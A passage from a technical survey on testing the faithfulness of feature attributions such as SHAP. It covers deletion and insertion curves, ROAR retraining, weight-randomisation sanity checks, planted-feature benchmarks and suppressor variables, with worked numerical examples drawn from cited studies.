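| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Area | Outputs during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 3, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 2, 3 | 1.75 |
| x2 first | 3, 2, 0 | 1.75 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.75 |

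The ranking with x1 first, which is also SHAP's, does better on both tests. But the tests use only the order of the features, so scores of 100 and 1 would do as well as SHAP's 2.5 and 0.5.

Two other tests suit explanations that simply name a set of important features, R. For attribution scores, R is usually the k highest-scored features. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

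comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R),

where s is the model's output for the prediction being explained. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features ought to hurt. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the important features alone ought to preserve the output.

Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual drop in output with the drop that the scores φ predict:

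infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

φ·I is the sum of each feature's score times the change in that feature. A lower value of the measure is better, but the value depends on which changes the tester draws. The table compares SHAP's scores in the worked example with the scores of 3 and 1 from multiplying each gradient by the feature's value.

| Changes tested | Infidelity of SHAP | Infidelity of gradient times value |
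|---|---|---|
| Resetting x1 or x2, one at a time | 0.25 | 0 |
| Resetting both together | 0 | 1 |
| All three changes, equally often | 0.17 | 0.33 |

A developer could therefore make either method win by choosing the changes. SHAP does well when features change together because its scores are complete.

Published figures need careful reading for similar reasons. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for rankings that optimise the insertion and deletion curves directly, so a high score shows that the search worked but isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. It reports the insertion area minus the deletion area, and repeats the test with a second way of altering the images because the results can depend on that choice. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) plots how often the predicted class changes, rather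 than the probability of that class. This reverses both tests, so a larger deletion area is better.

### When two tests disagree about the same explanation

The model f = max(x1, x2) outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), and the baseline is 0. An explanation of this output might name only x1.

Keeping x1 and resetting x2 leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect result. Resetting x1 and keeping x2 also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0 too, which is the worst possible result here. Both scores are correct because x1 is enough to produce the output, but the output does not depend on it, since x2 is also enough.

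With f = min(x1, x2), the same explanation gets the opposite results.

| Model | Sufficiency of "x1" (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness of "x1" (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| max(x1, x2) | 0 | 0 |
| min(x1, x2) | 1 | 1 |

SHAP gives each feature a score of 0.5 in both models. Someone who sees only those scores cannot tell whether resetting one feature would leave the output unchanged or reduce it to zero. Naming both features would satisfy both tests, but naming every feature would satisfy them in any model, so testers usually fix the number of features in advance.

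The conflict remains even when the number is fixed. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and an output of 20, and compared three lists of scores for the same prediction. They measured infidelity by changing one feature at a time, and used the two highest-scored features for the other two tests.

| Two highest-scored features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
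|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different attribution highest. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output. There is also no sampling error, so a larger experiment would not resolve the disagreement.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

Like marginal SHAP, all these tests may run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the output then falls, the cause may be the loss of important features or the unfamiliarity of the input.

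*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new model trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original model could not use it in that form.

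The collapse to 0.5% is real behaviour of the original model. But random pixels were enough to cause it, so it is weak evidence of which pixels led to the prediction on the intact photograph.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel in every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scored, with the average colour.
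3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than ranking the pixels at random on three image datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single estimate.

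Retraining reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the model they evaluated was then no longer the one that the scores explained. *GANMEX* (2020) describes deletion without retraining as a measure of a particular model, and ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR with an example that illustrates this shift. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the target, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, removing features in this order quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held up until the 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone and removal of the informative ones began. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR correctly identified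 the ranking as bad.

But all 16 features contain the same source of noise. A least-squares model gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because they help cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore depended on them, and the test without retraining detected this. ROAR's result is correct only as an answer to which features contain information about the target.

ROAR can also give a poor score to a faithful explanation. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the model is f = x1, marginal SHAP correctly assigns the whole attribution to x1. After the tester removes x1, a retrained model can use x2 and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recognise that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is removed, so they test several levels of removal. Testing several levels helps less when x2 has a score of zero, because x2 may then be among the last features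 removed.

The opposite error is also possible. Heatmaps that contain no information about the model can get a better ROAR result than heatmaps that do. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two independent coin flips, where the target is the result of the first. Half of the heatmaps highlight the first coin and half the second, depending on what the model relies on. After the tester removes the highlighted coin, the best possible accuracy is 75%. If every heatmap instead highlights the first coin, whatever the model relies on, the best accuracy falls to 50%, which is a better ROAR result.

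Song and colleagues found a similar effect on real images. They blurred heatmaps with two standard filters that used neither the model nor the image, and so could not add information about either. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other. Under ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, it improved the result in 76 and 78 comparisons. Some of the improvements were small.

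This is probably because ROAR gives higher scores when pixels are removed in solid patches. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from photographs of birds. Retrained models were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle, though neither pattern depended on a model. Comparing a smooth heatmap with scattered random pixels, as many ROAR studies do, therefore gives the heatmap an unfair advantage.

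### A retraining test on students' answers

Tables of named features avoid the problem of solid patches. In their September 2026 study of students' answers, Padi and colleagues applied a version of ROAR. They ranked the 13 features by average absolute TreeSHAP value on one group of students and tested the retrained models on another. They measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a random correct answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

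With all 13 features, the model for the larger dataset had an AUC of 0.777. The table shows the AUC after removing features and retraining, so a lower AUC indicates a better ranking. "Split gain" is how much each feature improved the boosted trees' fit during training.

| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation importance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
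| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

TreeSHAP beat random removal at every step, both on this dataset and on a smaller one. When only one feature was removed, the gap was about twice the standard deviation between random draws, so the larger removals are better evidence. But the two simpler rankings did about as well as TreeSHAP, and permutation importance did clearly better when seven features were removed. Padi and colleagues conclude that any reasonable importance ranking passes this test and that TreeSHAP is not uniquely faithful.

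They also removed features by theme. Removing the two features for question and skill difficulty lowered AUC by 0.056, more than the 0.044 drop from removing all four features for the student's past performance. This matches the TreeSHAP ranking, in which question difficulty came first.

The test also exposed a bug. An early version of the software calculated each skill's difficulty from all the training answers except the current one, so the model could infer the current answer from the difficulty value. This feature received 36% of the total SHAP importance, while the AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The rankings failed the removal test until Padi and colleagues fixed the calculation. The SHAP scores may have correctly reflected the faulty model's reliance on this feature. A retraining test measures how well new models predict, so it can fail because the data are wrong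 even when the scores are faithful.

Padi and colleagues tested only the overall ranking. They caution that their results do not show whether the scores for an individual student are faithful.

### Three choices behind every test

If tests conflict even when nobody has made a mistake, a developer needs some other way to choose between them. Shanklin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, propose describing each test by three choices:

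- the altered inputs with which it compares the original;
- what it counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison;
- how it combines the comparisons into one number.

They rewrite eight published tests in this form, including the five below. ROAR does not fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

| Test | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
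|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | Output changes by the amount the scores predict | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features reset to the baseline | Output falls more when the reset features have higher total scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The named features removed | Output falls a lot | One comparison only |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | Output stays high | One comparison only |
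| Insertion | Features restored in ranked order | Output is high at each step | Average |

On their account, the tests share a standard, because each one checks an explanation against the model's outputs. The tests differ because an explanation such as "x1" is ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean that x1 was enough to produce the output, or that the output depended on x1, and in the max example only the first is true. Developers should therefore justify each choice of measure by how people will use the explanation, rather than look for one correct measure of faithfulness.

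Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the value that replaces a missing feature is part of the question or only a detail of how it is measured. That value can determine the result, and the framework does not by itself prevent the test from using inputs unfamiliar to the model.

### Credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to credit refusals in the United States, where the law requires lenders to give applicants the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The disclosure is meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying this duty to complex algorithms, but the duty remains in force.

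Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their procedure groups related features into factors such as credit history and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It divides the difference in the model's output among the factors and lists those with the largest shares.

Two of the choices in this procedure concern the comparisons it makes. Shanklin and colleagues find good support for one of them.

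They argue that the reference profile should be an applicant who only just qualifies. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so applicants need to know where they fell short of the threshold, not how they differ from someone with excellent credit. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit a near-threshold reference but don't require it. The Wells Fargo procedure also allows one, but the researchers' illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

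**Joint effects.** The legal setting leaves open how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant fixes only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
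| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent enquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If two factors were both bad and either alone triggered the penalty, fixing just one would change nothing, as in the max example, so neither would appear in the notice. The rules require the actual principal reasons but do not specify how to rank factors that share an effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley shares must argue for them separately and explain how the resulting notice helps applicants. They leave for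 future work whether the procedure's other choices are justified, including what counts in a notice's favour and how to combine the comparisons.

### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Researchers can also change values inside a model. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Then they trained two small classifiers, or "probes", to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions.

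Researchers tested the SHAP scores of 116 features by increasing each feature separately inside GPT-2 and measuring the change in the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. If the scores reflected how strongly each feature influences GPT-2, features with larger scores should have had larger effects.

| Probe | Correlation of SHAP with the size of the effect | Correlation of SHAP with its direction |
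|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations with size were statistically significant but weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation in the features' ranks. Neither correlation with direction was significant. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times value agreed with one another much better for the neural probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

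The result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because SHAP explained the probes while the experiment measured GPT-2. A probe can use information that GPT-2 does not use when choosing its next word. SHAP's scores were exact for the linear probe, so some of the mismatch must come from differences between that probe and GPT-2.

Averaging explains much of SHAP's failure to match the direction of the effects. With a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in the test sentences and its mean in the background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so this difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The probe's raw weights, which are not averaged, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

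Xie and Al-Moubayed found that scores for individual sentences kept some information about the direction of features' effects that was lost in scores averaged over many sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the linear probe's scores for that sentence had an average correlation of 0.144 with the signed effects of switching features off. For the averaged scores, it was −0.311.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the internal features that had changed, scoring 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, SHAP scored only 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which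 changes too little to detect. These results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model on altered inputs to test an explanation can also use those runs to answer their original question. The impossibility theorem, which limits what complete and linear scores can reveal, does not apply to someone who looks at the model's outputs themselves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes a simple procedure for checking whether a prediction is sensitive to a feature:

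1. State the question in numbers. For example, does the predicted risk of default change by at least 1 percentage point if this applicant's income rises by up to 5% of its range?
2. Keep the other features fixed and draw random incomes from that interval.
3. Run the model on each altered application.
4. Answer "yes" if any output differs from the original.

If the model ignores income, this procedure never gives a false "yes". If the output does change by at least ε somewhere in an interval of width δ, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of finding the change with n runs as

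1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where L is the greatest steepness the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs find the change more than 90% of the time. The formula assumes that the change peaks away from the ends of the interval. If it peaks at one end, only half as much of the interval may reveal it, and the same level of confidence takes 11 runs.

Checking features in combination takes far more model runs, because the fraction in the formula must be raised to the power of the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, need roughly 20,000 runs, and 20 features need about 200 million. If the output changes most when all ten features have moved as far as they can, the worst case for ten features rises to about 22 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no way of choosing queries avoids this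 exponential growth for every possible model, though a model with a simpler structure may need far fewer runs.

The calculation requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, which developers of neural networks often do not know. Without a known limit, the output could jump between any two tested values, and a "no" would mean only that the runs found nothing. The person asking must also choose realistic changes, since raising an applicant's income while keeping their tax payments fixed may produce an impossible application.

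Testing a single feature directly can take fewer model runs than SHAP. In experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues used 20 altered copies of a case to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Their SHAP settings, with 100 background rows and 500 sampled subsets, allowed for up to 50,000 combinations per case. SHAP scores every feature at once, but testing ten features directly with 20 copies each would still take only 200 runs. However, Bilodeau and colleagues treated the direct method's answers as correct, so their experiments could not have shown it failing.

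In the credit example, the lender could reset each of the four factors alone and then each pair, which takes ten runs. Resetting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the log-odds by 4, and resetting both would lower them by the same amount. This joint effect can't be seen from the Shapley shares of 2 and 2. The lender would still have to decide whether to list one, both or neither of those factors as principal reasons.

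## Testing methods on randomised models and planted answers

Tests that change the input can disagree because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what the model has learned. They can erase what a model has learned and check that its explanations change. They can also build data in which an accurate model must use a particular feature, then check that the explanations assign importance to that feature.

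### Replacing the weights and shuffling the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of the first kind for image heatmaps.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights, the internal numbers set by training, with random ones and then reruns the attribution method on the same image. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in stages from the output layer back to the input, and also one layer at a time. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its heatmap should change substantially.

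The label test trains a new network on the training images with their labels shuffled, so the network can only memorise the labels. In the experiments, such networks exceeded 95% accuracy on their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method gives similar heatmaps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot reveal what the second network learned about how images relate to labels.

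Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without the scores' signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed because its heatmaps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop heatmaps together, also failed.

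Integrated Gradients and gradient times value had mixed results. Their heatmaps still looked like the original image after randomisation, but the signs of the scores changed. A linear model with four pixels, where each score is the pixel's value times its weight, shows how this can happen.

| Pixel value | Trained weight | Score | Random weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
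| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −1 | −4 |

The black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are, and the brightest pixel has the largest absolute score in both sets of scores. The rank correlation between the two sets is 1 when the signs are ignored and −0.33 when they are kept.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backprop. Most people would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline, so an edge map can pass for a good explanation. But the edge map would be the same for a broken classifier, so a heatmap's appearance is not evidence that it describes the model.

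### When the right heatmap shouldn't change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even a random network may respond to it. The correct heatmap would then highlight the digit for both the random and the trained network, and similar heatmaps would not show that the method ignores the model.

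They therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them (here the espresso) determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

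Yona and Greenfeld present example heatmaps rather than measured similarities. These examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop never responds to the model, but they don't show how reliably it does. On ordinary photographs, its heatmap may still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that a carefully designed version of the test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

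Test results also depend on how an analyst calculates the scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the step that multiplies gradients by the input. In its image experiments, the scores from Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant based on DeepLIFT then changed when the model's weights were randomised.

### Why the test cannot rank methods

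Binder, Weber and colleagues (*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, 2022) found that Guided Backprop and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the weight test. But these methods clearly beat the gradient-based ones when the researchers blurred the highest-scored patches of each image and measured the drop in the prediction. The researchers give two reasons for this conflict.

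The first is that noise lowers similarity. Two unrelated random heatmaps have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which gives them an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

Second, randomising from the output backwards leaves much of the network intact for most of the test. If the early layers ignore a patch of grass, no set of weights in the later layers can make the network respond to it. Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay influential after the later layers are randomised. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and the signals in one group are ten times as strong. The calculation used by Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group has the larger total effect only about 6% of the time. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some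 of its structure, and a method's heatmaps could change more only if the method were less faithful.

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test but recommend using it only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other compares only the original network with a fully random one, using

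(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before,

where entropy measures how widely the scores in a heatmap are spread over different values. A higher result is supposed to be better, since a random network should have a more disordered explanation.

The second version ranked Guided Backprop above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 result. Randomising the weights changed the attributions from all ten tested methods, including a SHAP variant, to some degree, so all ten passed when the test was treated as pass or fail. The revised versions were modestly more reliable than the original test, scoring between 0.53 and 0.74 across settings on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original.

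The entropy version can also penalise a correct explanation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that LIME and KernelSHAP gave every image patch the same score when a network was fully random, because the network's output no longer depended on the patches. Such a heatmap has zero entropy and would get −1, the worst possible result.

### How researchers use the test now

Recent papers treat the weight test as one diagnostic among several, and its result can depend on how similarity is measured. *Playing the network backward* randomises every layer and omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports two measures that give conflicting results for an image classifier's built-in explanations. After randomisation, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance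 would produce. Cosine similarity, like the distance between two sets of SHAP scores, hardly changes when nearly equal scores swap places, so it is a poor measure for smooth heatmaps with no negative scores.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the opposite pattern after randomising the last three layers of a network. The heatmaps from its new method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. An analyst should therefore report several measures and keep the signs of the scores where they are meaningful. The most informative comparison is with a fully random network, after checking that its outputs have changed.

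Failing such a check is good evidence that a method cannot be used to debug the model. A faithful method must pass, but passing does not prove that a method is faithful. For example, a method could ignore the image and use the model's weights to seed a random number generator that supplies the scores. Any change to the weights would change the scores, so the method would pass both tests while explaining nothing. Developers can also add a step that makes a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) did this for gradient times value and layer-wise relevance propagation by making the possible labels compete for each pixel.

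Exact SHAP scores will usually pass the weight-randomisation test because they depend on the model's outputs, which normally change when the weights are randomised. Passing does not resolve any of the earlier problems with what the scores mean. *GeoXplain* (2026), which ran the test on an AI weather model, similarly warns that passing does not establish scientific validity.

### Planted features and the main trap

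A planted feature allows a more demanding test than randomising the model, because the explanation must identify that feature, not just change. The obvious approach is to generate data in which only certain features carry information about the target, then measure how much credit a method gives them.

The information in a dataset does not determine which features a trained model uses. As earlier examples showed, a model may ignore an informative feature that duplicates another, or rely on a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target but helps the model cancel noise.

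In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark. Its images showed dogs or birds against backgrounds that perfectly matched the labels, and its designers said that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the animal, only the background or both. An explanation that highlighted the animal could therefore have been faithful.

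Newer benchmarks still rely on this assumption. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features, 15 of which are noise in its simplest dataset. It calculates the attributions it treats as correct from the formula that generated the labels, not from the trained network. It scores only the cases the network classifies correctly, about 921 of 1,000 in that dataset, which makes large errors by the network less likely. But the network may still have learned to use some of the noise features, and a method that gives those features credit would then be describing the network accurately.

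*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) plants geometric shapes on busy backgrounds. It acknowledges that explanations depend on the model, but assumes that its network uses each whole shape, even though a network could tell a square from a circle by one corner.

### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues' solution is to make every other feature useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign each photograph a random label.
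2. Alter the photographs with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region.
3. Train a network to predict the new labels.

A network that does not use the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most 50%, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. The correct region includes everywhere an alteration could have appeared, because a network may also rely on its absence.

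Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration, and 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. Of the five attribution methods tested on these networks, SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its total attribution, ignoring signs, in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would place 40% there, and the researchers expected nearly 100%. Performance varied with the type of alteration, and the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

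The missing 31% may not all be SHAP's error. Suppose a model outputs 3·x1 + x2, where each feature is −1 or 1, and predicts the label from the sign of the output. If the label always matches x1, the model is perfectly accurate. But x2 still changes the size of the output, and with a baseline of zeros SHAP correctly gives it a quarter of the total attribution. High accuracy proves that the network uses the planted feature, but other features may still affect its output.

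### Confirming reliance by intervention

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) get the correct attribution from the trained model instead of inferring it from the data. They change one part of the input, rerun the model and use the change in its output as the correct attribution.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on a benchmark of computer-generated birds with separate beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. Removing a wing reveals the background behind it, and the model's training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones it was trained on. The researchers extend this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. Their time-series model was not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.63 out of 1, but its reference answers are still valid because they describe what the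 model does, whether or not its predictions are correct. The researchers report significant limitations in the nine attribution methods they tested.

The reference answers still depend on which question the attributions are meant to answer. In the first worked example, these would be 3 and 1, so SHAP's scores of 2.5 and 0.5 would be marked down, even though they are exact answers to a different question.

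A simpler check shows whether a model uses a planted feature at all. Before scoring any attribution method, the analyst should add the feature to new cases that lack it, remove it from cases that have it, and record how often the prediction changes. Adding the feature shows whether it is enough to change a prediction, and removing it shows whether existing predictions depend on it. A second model that does not respond to either change can serve as a control.

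### Spurious signals that the user does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used half of this check to study whether an explanation would alert an engineer to a defect they did not already suspect.

They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images of one class, for instance adding the tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then added each signal to images that lacked it. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class associated with the signal, and as normal if less than 10% switched for every signal. The table gives SSIM results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the "ideal heatmap" highlights only the tag.

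| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But the values in the third row are only somewhat lower, so the methods also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. All four methods were poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

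The second row represents an engineer who has never seen a tagged image. Guided Backprop gave similar heatmaps for both models, so there was little sign that one was spurious. The other methods' heatmaps differed more, but an engineer would need a normal model for comparison and would have to know which differences mattered. The ideal heatmap may also be too strict a standard, because adding a tag shows that the tag can change a prediction but doesn't show that a spurious model ignores the bones.

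A study tested this more directly by asking 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw one of two other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. For spurious models, the median rating was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. The heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and saw explanations based on named concepts, such as "stripes".

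Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the heatmaps contain more information than people notice. They also criticise the similarity measures. In their simulation, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the table's first row, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000.

They instead trained a classifier to recognise spurious models from their explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes, then tested the classifier on explanations from 60 models it had not seen. With heatmaps, it was right 80% of the time for a planted square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It was often right even when the explanations were for images without the signal.

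This shows that the information is present, but not that an unsuspecting user could find it. The classifier had learned from 140 models already labelled as spurious or normal, all involving the signal it later had to detect. An engineer who has a single model and doesn't suspect a hospital tag has no such labelled models to learn from.

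## Comparing attributions with facts about the subject

People often compare an attribution with what they know about the subject. If an attribution for a model that diagnoses flu gives high scores to sneezing and headache, a doctor may take this as a sign that the model is sound. The comparison assumes that a good model relies only on features related to the disease, but some of the best models also rely on unrelated features. A score can therefore describe the model correctly and still be wrong as a statement about the subject.

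### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with two features. X2 is independent of the target Y, so X2 alone is no help in predicting Y. X1 is a measurement of Y that X2 distorts:

X1 = Y − X2.

The best model is f = X1 + X2, which recovers Y exactly. X2 is a suppressor variable because it improves predictions only by cancelling the distortion in X1.

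Suppose both features average zero and a case has Y = 1 and X2 = 2. Then X1 = −1, and the model's output is 1. Both coefficients are 1, so marginal SHAP gives −1 to X1 and +2 to X2. X2, which has no relation to the target, gets the larger score, and X1, the only informative feature, seems to count against the correct answer.

Haufe and colleagues also describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Suppose healthy blood pressure is 120 at age 40 and rises by half a point per year, and the disease adds 20 points at any age. A reading of 140 is a sign of disease in a 40-year-old but is normal for an 80-year-old. A good model therefore subtracts half a point for each year of age. If the average patient is 60, marginal SHAP gives the 80-year-old's age a score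 of −10 on the blood pressure scale. A reader could easily conclude that old age protects against the disease, although the disease is equally common at every age.

### The statistical association property

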